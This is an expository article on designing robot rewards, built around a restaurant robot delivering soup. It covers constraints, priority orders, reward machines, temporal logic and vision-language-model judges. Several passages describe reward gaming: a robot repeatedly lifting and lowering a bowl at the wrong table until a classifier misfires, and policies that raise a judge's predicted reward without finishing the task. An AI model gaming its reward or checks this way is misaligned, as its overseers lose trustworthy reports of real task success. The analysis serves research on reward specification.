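maximise E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …] subject to E[c₁ + γc₂ + γ²c₃ + …] ≤ d

E is the average over possible outcomes. For the soup, c is 1 for each step in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, and d is 0. The best policy within the limit takes the 30-step detour, takes the 60-step detour if it must, and refuses if there is no detour, so the designer never has to find p.

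Solving the problem usually reintroduces p as a weight called λ (lambda). The multiplier method trains the robot on the reward r − λc and adjusts λ during training. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, though never below zero. Suppose λ starts at 0 and rises by 0.05 for each kitchen step over the limit. While the robot keeps crossing the kitchen, λ rises to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.6, and at 0.6 the robot goes around. With a 60-step detour, λ would have climbed to 1.4, because the two routes tie at 1.2. The method finds the right weight for the building where the robot trains, so the designer doesn't have to find it by hand.

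The limit applies to an average, so if the owner sets d at 0.4 kitchen steps per delivery, the robot is allowed to cross the kitchen on one delivery in ten. The multiplier method also tends to swing back and forth in such cases. When λ is just above 0.45, the robot never enters the kitchen, which keeps the average under the limit, so λ falls. Once λ drops just below 0.45, the robot enters the kitchen on every delivery and exceeds the limit, so λ rises again.

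Some compromises are never the best option, whatever the weight. A third route of 26 steps, 2 of them in the kitchen, would return 7.4 − 2p. It would beat the way around only if p were below 0.2 and the short route only if p were above 0.7, so no value of p makes it the best of the three. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) lists this as a general weakness of weighted sums. A limit of 2 kitchen steps on every delivery would select the third route, but a limit of 2 on average would not. With γ = 1 and no penalty, alternating between the other two routes also averages 2 kitchen steps and returns an average of 7.9, compared with 7.4 for the third route.

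*SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulated homes, the robot had to find objects, pick them up or fetch them. Each unsafe event, such as a collision or damage to fragile things nearby, counted as 1. On the search task, a robot trained only to succeed found the object 82% of the time, with about 12 unsafe events per attempt. Adding a penalty for these events to the reward cut them to about 5, but success fell to 75%. With a limit on the events and the multiplier method, the robot had about 2 per attempt and succeeded 87% of the time.

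Zhang and colleagues used a rule of thumb to set the limit at 20% of the success-only robot's cost, so it reflects how careless that robot was, not what a family would tolerate. A limit of 10% made the robot safer but could slightly lower its success. On the fetching task, even the constrained robot had about 8 unsafe events per attempt. When the task was impossible, it explored cautiously for a while and then often stopped, averaging about 2 unsafe events against 72 for the success-only robot.

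In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) objected that a limit on the average still allows occasional serious violations, and that a single multiplier fitted during training can't adjust when conditions change. Their method estimates whether the robot can still stay safe from where it is. If so, training optimizes only for the task; otherwise, it optimizes only for getting back to safety. Across five simulated environments, this cut the safety cost by 57% on average compared with SafeVLA and raised success by 13 percentage points. But the robot reached its goal without any violation in only 32% to 68% of attempts, depending on the environment. The method also relied on hand-set weights in two of the environments. There, a vision-language model rated each camera image on five questions, and the method added up the ratings with weights such as 5 for the distance to the nearest obstacle and 3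 for room to manoeuvre.

In practice, limits are easier for people to understand than weights. In Kim and colleagues' example, using three limits cut the rounds of tuning from nine to three, and one of the limits was a foot-slip speed of 0.1 metres per second. The team was testing its own method, and a more careful engineer might have needed fewer than nine rounds. But a speed in metres per second means the same thing on another robot, while a weight of 1,000 does not. The team also found a limit of exactly zero hard to meet when outcomes involve chance, so it used small values such as 0.025 instead. For an absolute prohibition, a designer can add a separate check that runs while the robot is operating. *VLSA* (2025) proposes such a layer for vision-language-action models, on the grounds that learning alone usually treats safety as a soft goal.

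Limits can also conflict. Suppose the owner forbids the kitchen and requires every soup to arrive within 20 steps. The only route fast enough goes through the kitchen, so no policy meets both limits, and the multiplier method keeps raising its weights without settling. Even limits the robot can meet may leave only bad options. If the detour is blocked and the designer has removed the option to refuse, the best behaviour within the kitchen limit is to take the soup to table 3.

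### Putting the criteria in order

When limits conflict, someone has to decide which one gives way. A strict priority order, which researchers call a lexicographic order, settles this in advance. The robot compares its options on the first criterion and uses the second only to break ties, just as a dictionary sorts words by their second letter only when their first letters match. *Hierarchical Task Model Predictive Control for Sequential Mobile Manipulation Tasks* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to find the best achievable result on the first criterion, make that result a constraint, and then optimise the next criterion.

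For the soup, the robot's priorities could be, in order, to stay out of the kitchen, serve table 7 and take few steps. This ranking gives the 30-step detour, the 60-step detour and the refusal without any weight or limit. In a small example with no chance events, a penalty above 2.2 does the same. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that, in general, no single number can reproduce a strict order. Even with a penalty of p = 1,000, the robot would accept a 1-in-20,000 chance of taking a step in the kitchen to save one step of walking.

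That strictness is also the main drawback. If there is any chance that the robot will swerve into the kitchen on the way around, refusing is safer on the first criterion, so the robot never delivers anything. The designer can avoid this by treating differences in risk below some threshold as ties, but then has to choose the threshold.

Recent experiments suggest that a priority order helps most when conditions vary. *Steering Generative Robot Policies with Lexicographic Preferences* (2026) compared a priority order with fixed weights. In two tasks with robot arms, where the costs stayed on a similar scale, a well-chosen weight worked as well as the priority order. In navigation, where the scale changed from one attempt to the next, no single weight worked for every attempt. In a toy problem, the priorities were to avoid walls, then to avoid a lawn, then to take a short path. Only 5 of 20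 weight settings avoided every wall.

The right order may depend on the situation. *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025) tested a mobile robot that switches between orders according to context, and acknowledged that choosing the orders is partly an ethical decision. A restaurant owner might rank the kitchen rule above delivery when the robot is carrying soup, but below it when the robot is carrying medicine to a guest who is having an allergic reaction.

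## Which rules cannot be scored from the present moment alone?

A robot can follow one kitchen rule for soup and another for medicine because it can see which is on its tray. Other rules depend on earlier events. Reinforcement learning normally uses a Markov reward, which depends only on the present state and action. A rule fits that form only if the state records what the rule depends on.

A designer can score the rule "avoid the zone while carrying food" without any history if the state includes the robot's position and the load on its tray. The designer can subtract a point for every step the robot takes in the zone with food on its tray, and nothing when the tray is empty. If the state included only the position, the designer could not score the rule.

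"Bring a different item from last time" is harder to score because it depends on the previous delivery. Suppose a guest has lunch in the restaurant every day and likes variety. On Tuesday the robot stands at the counter with an empty tray, between the soup and the salad. The scene is the same whether it brought soup or salad on Monday, so a Markov reward must give picking up the soup the same score in both cases. The policy can't tell the two cases apart either, because it also chooses from the state alone. Adding the last item delivered to the state solves both problems. The designer can then give a point whenever the new item differs from the last one.

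### A task with no Markov reward

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proves that there are tasks that no Markov reward can express. In the simplest version of the result, a task is a set of acceptable policies. A reward expresses the task if all the acceptable policies earn the same return and every other policy earns less.

Their counterexample has two states and two actions, and the task is to choose each action in exactly one state. For example, a restaurant robot might serve guest A and then guest B. The guests share their food, so the owner wants one soup and one salad and doesn't mind who gets which. The state records which guest is next but not what guest A got. Let a₁ and a₂ be the rewards for bringing guest A soup and salad, respectively, and b₁ and b₂ the same for guest B.

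| Guest A | Guest B | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soup | Salad | Yes | a₁ + b₂ |
| Salad | Soup | Yes | a₂ + b₁ |
| Soup | Soup | No | a₁ + b₁ |
| Salad | Salad | No | a₂ + b₂ |

The two acceptable returns add up to a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. Both acceptable policies therefore can't earn more than both unacceptable ones, because then the acceptable returns would have a larger sum. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies b₁ and b₂ by γ in both sums.

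The designer can get around this by rewarding only one policy the owner would be content with, such as serving soup to guest A and salad to guest B. The problem returns when the designer can't choose in advance, for example because a human waiter sometimes serves guest A first and the robot's state doesn't include what the waiter brought.

According to *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024), a set of policies is the full set of best policies for some Markov reward if and only if each state can be given a menu of allowed actions such that the acceptable policies are those that always pick from the menus. The shared lunch fails this condition because both menus would have to include both dishes, which would also allow soup twice. "Always go in the same direction" fails for the same reason, since the menu for every square would have to contain all four directions.

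Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some of the tasks had no Markov reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the tasks were random, the exact shares mean little for a restaurant. They also showed that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments without any single reward that works in both, which is closer to the designer's problem with the kitchen penalty.

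All of this assumes a fixed state. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) describes the limit as applying to rewards that are Markov "with respect to the same state space", and a designer who can add information to the state can often remove that limit. The designer can also use several rewards instead of one. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that several Markov rewards together can always characterise a set of deterministic policies. For the lunch, the designer could count soups and salads separately and require at least one of each.

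Recording everything that happened would also work in principle, but the number of possible histories grows exponentially. Thirty lunches with a choice of two dishes at each give more than a billion histories, so the designer has to decide which part of the past to keep.

### Recording the last subtask

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, kept just one piece of the past, the subtask that the robot has just finished. Their robots work in subtasks such as "pick up an egg" or "deliver an egg". A high-level policy chooses the next subtask, and a low-level policy chooses the individual actions. Each has its own reward:

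- The high-level reward r_H(o⁻, s, o) depends on the previous subtask o⁻, the state s and the new subtask o.
- The low-level reward r_L(s, o, a) depends on the state s, the current subtask o and the action a.

Qian and colleagues proved that a high-level and a low-level reward together can express rules that an ordinary reward r(s, a), which they call flat, can't. First, suppose two subtasks leave the robot in the same state, and the designer wants a different follow-up after each. A flat reward has to give the same numbers whichever subtask came before, but the high-level reward can favour the right follow-up in both cases. Second, suppose the robot should keep away from a stool only while it is fetching an egg, and the state doesn't show what it is fetching. A flat reward has to penalise closeness to the stool always or never, but the low-level reward can depend on the subtask.

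Both proofs rely on a state that omits the subtasks. A designer who added the previous and current subtask to the state could write the same rules as a flat reward.

Qian and colleagues tested the idea in three simulated domains:

- In Rescue World, a robot on a grid collects and delivers food and medical supplies in eight subtasks. It should finish one type before it switches to the other, and avoid hazardous zones while it carries supplies.
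- In iTHOR, a realistic household simulator, it moves apples and eggs from a dining table to a sink, also in eight subtasks. It should deliver a different kind of item from the one before, and keep away from a stool on the way to pick up or deliver an egg.
- In Kitchen, a variant of the cooking game Overcooked, it makes a salad in five subtasks and should chop the ingredients in a preferred order. Fixed controllers carry out each subtask, so this domain has no low-level rule.

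The language model GPT-4o wrote the rewards as code from plain-English descriptions, producing 24 candidates for each method and domain. Qian and colleagues trained policies on them, dropped the candidates whose policies didn't complete the task, and counted how many of the rest reached expert-level alignment, meaning the highest possible score on a hand-written measure of the rule. For comparison, they also trained robots on the task alone.

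| Domain and rule | Task reward only | Flat reward | Hierarchical reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World: one type at a time | 20% | 12.5% | 76.9% |
| Rescue World: avoid zones while carrying | 0% | 62.5% | 76.9% |
| Rescue World: both rules | 0% | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| iTHOR: different item each time | 0% | 0% | 87.5% |
| iTHOR: avoid the stool for eggs | 0% | 0% | 75% |
| iTHOR: both rules | 0% | 0% | 62.5% |
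| Kitchen: chopping order | 0% | 10% | 92.9% |

The Rescue World results fit the theory well. The state shows whether the robot is carrying something, so a flat reward can express the rule about zones, and the gap there is small. The rule about finishing one type first depends on the previous delivery, and on that rule the flat rewards did no better than no rule. Qian and colleagues attribute the flat rewards' few successes to coincidence. The samples are small, since with at most 24 candidates, 69.2% can only be 9 policies out of 13.

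A second experiment used rewards written by experts, which helps to separate what a flat reward can't express from what GPT-4o failed to write. In Rescue World and iTHOR, all the hierarchical policies followed the high-level rules and none of the flat ones did. The expert's flat reward could only keep the iTHOR robot away from the stool at all times, whatever it was fetching. In Kitchen, both kinds of expert reward worked every time, because the ingredients show what the robot has chopped. The gap of 10% to 93% there therefore reflects how hard the flat reward was for GPT-4o to write. It had to work out from coordinates whether the robot was chopping an onion, and only one flat candidate got the order right.

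Thirty people recruited online, half for Rescue World and half for Kitchen, also watched videos of the robots. They rated how well each robot followed the written rules, from 1 to 5, without knowing which method had produced it. The hierarchical robots averaged 4.76 for finishing one type first and 4.47 for the chopping order, while the flat ones averaged 2.42 and 1.70. The two methods got similar ratings for avoiding the zones. Overall, the hierarchical robots in Rescue World scored 4.64 and the flat ones 3.46. In Rescue World, 54% of the hierarchical policies received full marks overall from every participant, compared with 12.5% of the flat ones.

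The comparison has some weaknesses. The prompts for hierarchical rewards listed the subtasks and separated the high-level rule from the low-level one, while the prompts for flat rewards did neither, so part of the gap may come from better instructions. Qian and colleagues also didn't test a flat reward on a state that included the last subtask, which would have shown whether the hierarchy matters or only the record of the last subtask. The record is also too short for a guest who wants something different from the last two lunches.

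### Reward machines

A reward machine lets the designer choose what to record. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it as a small diagram of states alongside the robot's environment. It has a starting state, a rule for moving between states when certain events happen, a rule for the reward in each state, and sometimes final states that end the attempt. A separate labelling function lists the events at each step, such as "the robot is at the office".

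In their example, a robot has to bring coffee to an office without stepping on the decorations on the floor.

1. The machine starts in state u₀, which means that the robot doesn't have the coffee yet.
2. If the robot reaches the coffee, the machine moves to u₁. If it steps on a decoration, the attempt ends with no reward.
3. In u₁, reaching the office ends the attempt with a reward of 1. Stepping on a decoration again ends it with nothing.

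Arriving at the office earns 1 when the machine is in state u₁ and 0 when it is in u₀, although the robot is standing on the same square. The reward is therefore Markov only if the state includes the machine's state as well as the robot's surroundings. The robot can then learn with ordinary methods, provided that its policy uses both.

For the guest who likes variety, the machine needs only three states: nothing delivered yet, soup last, and salad last. Serving salad earns a point in the "soup last" state and none in the "salad last" state. To keep track of the last two lunches, the designer adds more states.

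A machine can count only so far because it must have a finite number of states. It can allow up to three trips through the dining room by using a different state for each number of trips so far. It can't require as many soups as salads over an unlimited number of deliveries, because the difference between the two could grow without limit. Few service rules seem to need unlimited counting.

Reward machines can also speed up learning. The robot has access to the whole diagram, so after one step it can work out the reward for that step in every machine state. This means it can learn something about walking to the office with coffee by walking there without it.

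### Writing the rule as a formula

Drawing a diagram for every rule is tedious, and it is easy to forget an arrow. Software can instead generate the diagrams from formulas in temporal logic, a formal language for conditions over time. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs, 2026) explains how temporal logic works for robots.

The starting points are statements that are true or false at each moment, called atomic propositions. For the soup, let d stand for "the robot sets the soup down at table 7" and k for "the robot is in the kitchen". Linear temporal logic, the most common version, combines such statements with "and" (∧), "not" (¬), "if … then" (⇒) and four operators for time:

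- F d: d is true now or at some later moment ("eventually").
- G d: d is true now and at every later moment ("always").
- X d: d is true at the next moment.
- k U d: d becomes true at some point, and k is true at every moment until then ("until").

"Deliver to table 7 and never enter the kitchen" becomes

F d ∧ G ¬k

The left half requires the delivery to happen at some point, and the right half requires "not in the kitchen" to be true at every moment. Other common rules are just as short. If s means "the starter arrives" and m means "the main course arrives", then ¬m U s means that the main course does not arrive until the starter has. G (order ⇒ F serve) means that every order eventually leads to a serving.

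The next step is to turn the formula into an automaton, a set of states with rules for moving between them at each moment of the robot's attempt. Three states are enough for the soup example.

| Automaton state | If the robot is in the kitchen | If it sets the soup down at table 7 | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending (start) | Go to Broken | Go to Done | Stay |
| Done | Go to Broken | Stay | Stay |
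| Broken | Stay | Stay | Stay |

An attempt satisfies the formula if it ends in Done. (For tasks that never end, such as a patrol, the automaton needs a different test, for example that it returns to a certain state again and again.)

The designer now gives 10 points for moving from Pending to Done, rather than for any delivery to table 7, and keeps the penalty of 0.1 per step.

| What the robot does | Automaton state at the end | Return |
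|---|---|---|
| Carries the soup to table 7 around the kitchen | Done | 7.0 |
| Refuses the order | Pending | 0 |
| Carries the soup to table 3 | Pending | −0.6 |
| Carries the soup to table 7 through the kitchen | Broken | −1.2 |

When the robot arrives at table 7, the room looks the same whichever route it took. A Markov reward based only on the room must give 10 points either way, which is why the designer previously needed a separate penalty for each kitchen step. If the reward can also use the automaton's state, which is Pending after the long route and Broken after the short one, it can score the two arrivals differently while still depending only on the present.

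This reward also works better when the building changes. If the way around grows to 60 steps, it still returns 4.0 and remains the best choice, and if the way around is blocked, the robot refuses the order. If the robot swerves over the kitchen threshold on one trip in a hundred, the expected return is about 6.9, so it keeps delivering. With the penalty of 1,000 per kitchen step, the same rate of swerving made it refuse every order.

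The robot still trades some risk of breaking the rule for speed. Because a successful delivery earns 10 points and each step subtracts 0.1, the robot will accept one extra percentage point of risk of entering the kitchen if that saves slightly more than one step. It maximises the chance of satisfying the formula only if there is no step penalty and γ = 1. After a swerve, the automaton stays in Broken for good, so the robot can no longer earn the 10 points, and its best option is to get rid of the soup at the nearest table. The designer can end the attempt at the first violation, as in the coffee example, but then a person has to fetch the soup.

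The rule "eventually deliver the soup" has no deadline, so soup that arrives after three hours satisfies it. Signal temporal logic adds time limits and measured quantities, such as delivery within 120 seconds or a distance of at least half a metre from every guest. It can also measure how well an attempt meets a rule. For "always keep half a metre away", the score is the smallest distance from any guest during the attempt minus half a metre, so an attempt that barely keeps the distance scores just above zero and a collision scores −0.5.

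### What a formula guarantees

*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes two kinds of guarantee that formal methods offer. Synthesis builds a plan or controller that satisfies the formula. Verification tries to prove that an existing controller satisfies it. One common verification technique explores every possible run of a model of the system, and either confirms that all of them satisfy the formula or produces one that doesn't. Training a robot on rewards from an automaton gives neither guarantee, because learning may stop at a policy that still sometimes breaks the rule.

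Both guarantees hold only for the model. Tumova and colleagues point out that many methods assume perfect models of the robot and its surroundings, which aren't available in real restaurants. The labels also have to be right. A robot that misjudges where the kitchen begins can break the rule while its automaton stays in Pending.

Even with a perfect model, the robot is correct only relative to the formula, and the formula may be wrong. In their tutorial, Tumova and colleagues want a robot to avoid an epoxy floor and write ¬G epoxy. This means the robot is not always on the epoxy floor, so a verifier would approve a robot that crosses the floor once and leaves. The correct formula is G ¬epoxy, which means the robot is never on it. Manganaris and colleagues make a similar slip in a formula for staying out of a conference room whenever it is busy. The formula lacks a pair of brackets, and under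 the usual reading rules it restricts the robot only if the room is busy forever. Neither slip affects the argument around it, but specialists made both in texts meant to teach the notation.

A formula can also leave criteria out, just as a written reward can. F d ∧ G ¬k doesn't mention spills, for example.

### Translating rules from ordinary language

Few restaurant owners will write G ¬k themselves. Earlier tools let people build formulas from structured English or on a graphical interface, and language models can now translate ordinary sentences into them. *ConformalNL2LTL* (Sundarsingh, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a translator that lets the user set a target success rate. One of its test instructions, to pick up a bottle in one room "but never enter living room 1", has the same logical form as the rule for the soup.

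The translator builds the formula one symbol at a time:

1. It asks GPT-4o ten times for the next symbol and counts how often each answer comes up.
2. It keeps every answer above a certain frequency. Sundarsingh and colleagues set this threshold with 200 instructions whose correct formulas they knew.
3. If only one answer is left, the translator adds it to the formula.
4. If several are left, it puts the same question to a second model, DeepSeek-V3, and keeps the answers that both models support.
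5. If there are still several, the user chooses.

With a target of 99%, the translator got 99.24% of the formulas right, and users had to help with 4% of them, compared with 36.5% without the second model. With a target of 95%, it got 94.44% right and needed no help. Both language models are old, so newer ones probably make fewer mistakes.

But a better model can't settle what an ambiguous instruction means. One instruction in the test set told the robot to avoid region 5 until it reached street 4 "while delivering" a pass from a house to an office. This could mean that the delivery must wait until the robot reaches street 4, or that the delivery doesn't depend on reaching street 4. Sundarsingh and colleagues chose the second reading and counted the first as an error, but noted that another user might choose differently. Their guarantee applies to instructions like those in the calibration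 set, as interpreted by the same person.

It helps if people can check the translation before the robot moves. *Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (Quartey, 2026) describes a system called LIMP that turns an instruction into explicit constraints and a map specific to it, and shows the user how the robot has interpreted the instruction. In Quartey's example, a robot carries a book to a sofa. Reaching the sofa while avoiding some region is a different task from just reaching the sofa, and a user who sees only the destination can't tell which interpretation the robot is using.

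### Learning the formula by asking questions

People who can't write a formula may still recognise a bad delivery, so some methods learn formulas from demonstrations of good behaviour, sometimes with bad examples as well. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, Roy and Huang (2026) let the learning algorithm choose the examples. The algorithm keeps a list of every formula up to a certain size that fits the user's answers so far. It then finds a sequence of events that one formula accepts and another rejects, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable, so either answer eliminates at least one formula.

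For the soup, the list might include F d ∧ G ¬k (deliver the soup and never enter the kitchen) and ¬k U d (stay out of the kitchen until the soup is delivered). The long way around satisfies both rules, while the short way violates them. A robot that delivers the soup by the long way and then drives back through the kitchen satisfies only the second rule, so the learner queries the owner about that trip.

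In Roy and Huang's example, a service robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. One question was whether the robot may pick up twice and then deliver once, and the answer was no. The learner needed 16 such questions to find the right formula when it had a hint in ordinary language that a delivery should follow a pickup, and 20 without the hint.

For all 36 target formulas, the learner found the right one when it compared all the remaining candidates, up to 5.1 million of them. After ten initial examples, it needed an average of 6.2 more questions when any sequence of events was possible, and 2.5 in simulated environments that ruled some sequences out. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%.

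In all these experiments, the user was a program that never gave a wrong answer. A tired waiter would make mistakes, and one wrong answer can permanently eliminate the right formula. Roy and Huang also set the learner's size limit just above the size of the right formula, which nobody would know in a restaurant. The user also judges a list of events rather than the scene itself. If the list contains only pickups and deliveries, a delivery with spilled soup looks the same as a clean one, and the robot can't learn to avoid spills however many questions it asks.

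## How does the robot know that it has reached the right table?

The formula for the soup relies on statements such as "the robot sets the soup down at table 7". A person or a program has to decide at each step whether such a statement is true. In a restaurant, software usually does this from sensor readings, so the reward can only be as accurate as those readings.

### What "table 7" becomes

Today's serving robots store table 7 as a point on a map, and the robot has arrived when its estimated position is close enough to that point. The estimate may be wrong, or the table may have moved, for example because a large party pushed two tables together. A designer could instead put a printed marker on each table for the camera to read, but a napkin can cover the marker, or a cleaner can put it back on the wrong table. A third option is an image classifier, a program that labels a camera picture,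 for example as "table 7". It needs no marker, but it may confuse two tables with the same cloth and chairs.

A robot may therefore bring the soup to table 3 instead of table 7 for two reasons. The first version of the reward gave points for any table, so the criterion was missing. Even when the reward gives points only for table 7, the robot still earns 10 points at table 3 if the software misreads the table. A guest sees the same mistake in both cases. The designer has to know which it was, because a missing criterion must be added to the formula, whereas a misread table may require a better camera.

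### How a rare error becomes a habit

Suppose the owner has locked the kitchen, so that a correct delivery takes 30 steps and returns 7.0. A classifier decides whether the soup is at table 7. It always recognises table 7, but it also mistakes table 3 for table 7 with probability f. A robot that sets the soup down at table 3 after 6 steps then has an expected return of

10f − 0.6

With f = 5%, this is −0.1, and the robot does much better by going to table 7. Table 3 would be better only if f exceeded 76%.

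This holds if the attempt ends when the robot first sets the bowl down. A designer might prefer to let the robot correct its mistakes, and end the attempt only when the classifier reports table 7. But then the robot can stay at table 3, lift the bowl and set it down again until the classifier makes an error. Each extra try takes two steps and costs 0.2 points. If the errors are independent, the robot needs 1/f tries on average, so its expected return is

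10 − 0.6 − 0.2(1/f − 1)

| Error rate at table 3 | Return with one try | Return with repeated tries |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.1 | 5.6 |
| 10% | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| 100% | 9.4 | 9.4 |

Above an error rate of about 7.7%, lifting and lowering the bowl at table 3 earns more than the correct delivery.

The 100% row is more plausible than it looks, because a published error rate is an average over many pictures. A classifier that is wrong about 5 of 100 test pictures may be wrong about every picture of table 3 in evening light and right about all the others. During training, the robot tries many places and shifts towards whatever earned the most reward, so it ends up at table 3 in the evening, where the classifier is always wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes how, more generally, a learner may prefer states where a sensor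 error produces the highest reward although the true reward is small. In the paper's analysis, standard learning methods did poorly even under strong simplifying assumptions.

Missing a correct delivery does less harm than rewarding a wrong one. If the classifier misses one correct delivery in five, the return for going to table 7 falls from 7.0 to 5.0, which is still higher than the return for a single try at table 3 unless f is above 56%. The robot learns more slowly, but the missed deliveries don't reward any wrong behaviour. Consistent with this, experiments in *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that false positives, meaning rewards for successes that never happened, lowered the final training score more than missed successes did.

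### Reward machines with unreliable sensors

An error can do more damage when the reward depends on the past. If the software wrongly reports that the robot has entered the kitchen, the automaton for the soup moves to Broken and stays there for the rest of the attempt.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, kept the reward machine but gave the policy a probability for each of its states, such as 90% Pending and 10% Broken. They compared three ways of estimating the machine's state:

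- The naive method treats the detector's output at each step as true and moves the machine accordingly, so it never expresses any doubt.
- Independent updating adjusts the probabilities at each step as if every reading were fresh evidence.
- Temporal dependency modelling estimates the machine's state directly from everything observed so far, typically with a neural network. It can allow for the fact that repeated readings of the same thing tend to be wrong together.

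In the simplest test, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. If it digs at a spot with an estimated 30% chance of gold, independent updating raises the estimated probability that the robot has gold to 51% after a second dig there, and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs, although digging again doesn't change whether the spot contained gold. Robots trained this way dug in the same place repeatedly, much like the soup robot lifting and lowering its bowl. In a driving simulation, robots trained with the naive method often reversed through red lights, because their only camera faced forward and didn't show the light. In a simulated home, independent updating left a cleaning robot standing in the hall while its estimated probability that the kitchen was clean kept rising.

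In all four test environments, robots using temporal dependency modelling did about as well as a robot with perfect information about events. Robots with a memory but no reward machine made little progress. However, Li and colleagues trained the estimators for the three larger environments on 2,000 correctly labelled attempts each, and the robots received true rewards throughout training. A simulator can supply these labels and rewards because it stores the position of every table. The method helps a robot act sensibly when it is unsure what has happened, but it doesn't correct a wrong reward.

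Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, went further and had the robot learn the reward machine itself from unreliable readings. One of their examples shows that an accurate sensor can still often be wrong when it fires. Two of the 108 squares in a simulated office contain coffee, and the coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, whether or not there is coffee. Out of 10,800 randomly chosen squares, 200 would have coffee. The sensor would fire on 198 of those and on 106 of the 10,600 squares without coffee, so when it fires, the chance of coffee is only 65%. For a robot that could be at any of 30 tables, a "table 7" sensor with the same accuracy would be right 77% of the times it fired.

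With sensors that were 80% to 100% accurate, robots that learned their own machines mostly did about as well as robots with handwritten machines. An older method that assumes sensor readings are correct did much worse once the sensors made any errors. With 80% accurate sensors, the robots could learn to visit up to three places in order, did worse with four, and mostly failed with five, because longer tasks left too few attempts without a misreading to learn from.

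Parac and colleagues also assumed that the robot finds out for certain whether an attempt succeeded, for example from a human supervisor. The readings during the attempt may be noisy, but somebody still has to confirm that the soup reached table 7.

### Vision-language models as judges

Supervising thousands of attempts takes a lot of human time, so researchers increasingly use vision-language models instead, which take images and text as input and produce text. The model receives the instruction and a recording of the attempt, then labels the attempt a success or failure or gives it a score. In principle, one model can judge any task that someone can describe, without a new classifier for each.

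Training such a judge takes examples of failure, but most robot recordings show successes. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned recordings of successes into examples of failure in two ways. They kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. They also cut videos off before the robot had finished. The full training set had about 45,000 scored examples, including the original successes and some real failures. They used it to train two models that score attempts from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect).

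On 2,831 attempts whose scores a person had checked, the larger model was off by 0.67 points on average, the best result among 22 models. GPT-5 mini was off by 0.69 and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, by 0.91. Without the manufactured failures, the smaller model's average error rose from 0.85 to 1.45.

Lee and colleagues then used these scores to train a real robot arm on two tasks, and measured success over 20 trials each.

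| Who or what gave the reward | Toy monkey placed on towel | Drawer opened |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| A person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, larger model | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

Some of the errors were obvious to any human viewer. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt that left the drawer closed, and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. When asked to describe the first video, it described the gripper closing around the handle and pulling, but the video did not clearly show either action.

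The judge is also less accurate on recordings from other sources. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,197 attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a model identifies correctly, so guessing scores 50%. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 77%. It dates from 2025, and newer models may well do better.

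All five models trained specifically to judge robots scored below the general models they were built from. The larger RoboReward model got 62% and its base model 68%, whereas Lee and colleagues had found the opposite order on their own test. Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained the judge in *Guardian* on failures they made by altering successful attempts. It scored 85% and 74% on its developers' two test sets, but averaged about 60% on the others. Another specialist, RoboFAC, had a published accuracy of 81% on a test in which 80% of the attempts were failures. On a balanced sample from the same source, it labelled all 30 failures and 28 of the 30 successes as failures.

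Most of the better models lean the other way, toward reporting success in doubtful cases, if the one whose reasoning Navasardyan and colleagues could read is typical. When a robot left a toy at the mouth of a drawer, that model's written reasoning included the question of whether the toy was inside but no answer, and the model still judged the attempt a success. When these judgments are used as a reward, wrongly reporting success is worse than wrongly reporting failure.

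A judge can be much more accurate when the attempts resemble those it was trained on. In *RoboJev*, Chen (2026) trained a judge on 52,598 recorded attempts and reported a balanced accuracy of 95.2% on 268 new attempts by a single model of robot arm. A restaurant chain with one type of robot and fixed cameras would be closer to this test than to FailBench. But about one verdict in twenty would still be wrong, and a test on recordings can't show what happens when a robot learns from the judge's verdicts.

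In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), researchers trained a policy for assembling a nut using only a vision-language model's rewards. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) describes this as the main way general models such as GPT-5 and Gemini failed when used to provide rewards. A model trained specifically to provide rewards more often failed by giving scores too flat or noisy to learn from, which wastes training time but doesn't teach the robot to get high rewards without completing the task.

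### What a camera cannot show

In FailBench, the best models did very well when an object's motion was enough to show whether the robot had succeeded, but poorly when success depended on contact. On a set of assembly tasks with small parts, no model scored above 60%. In one failed attempt to pick up grapes, one camera showed the grapes apparently between the robot's fingers, while two others showed them still on the table. The model had all three views and still judged the attempt a success. Cropping the picture to the relevant part raised the best model's average by only about two points.

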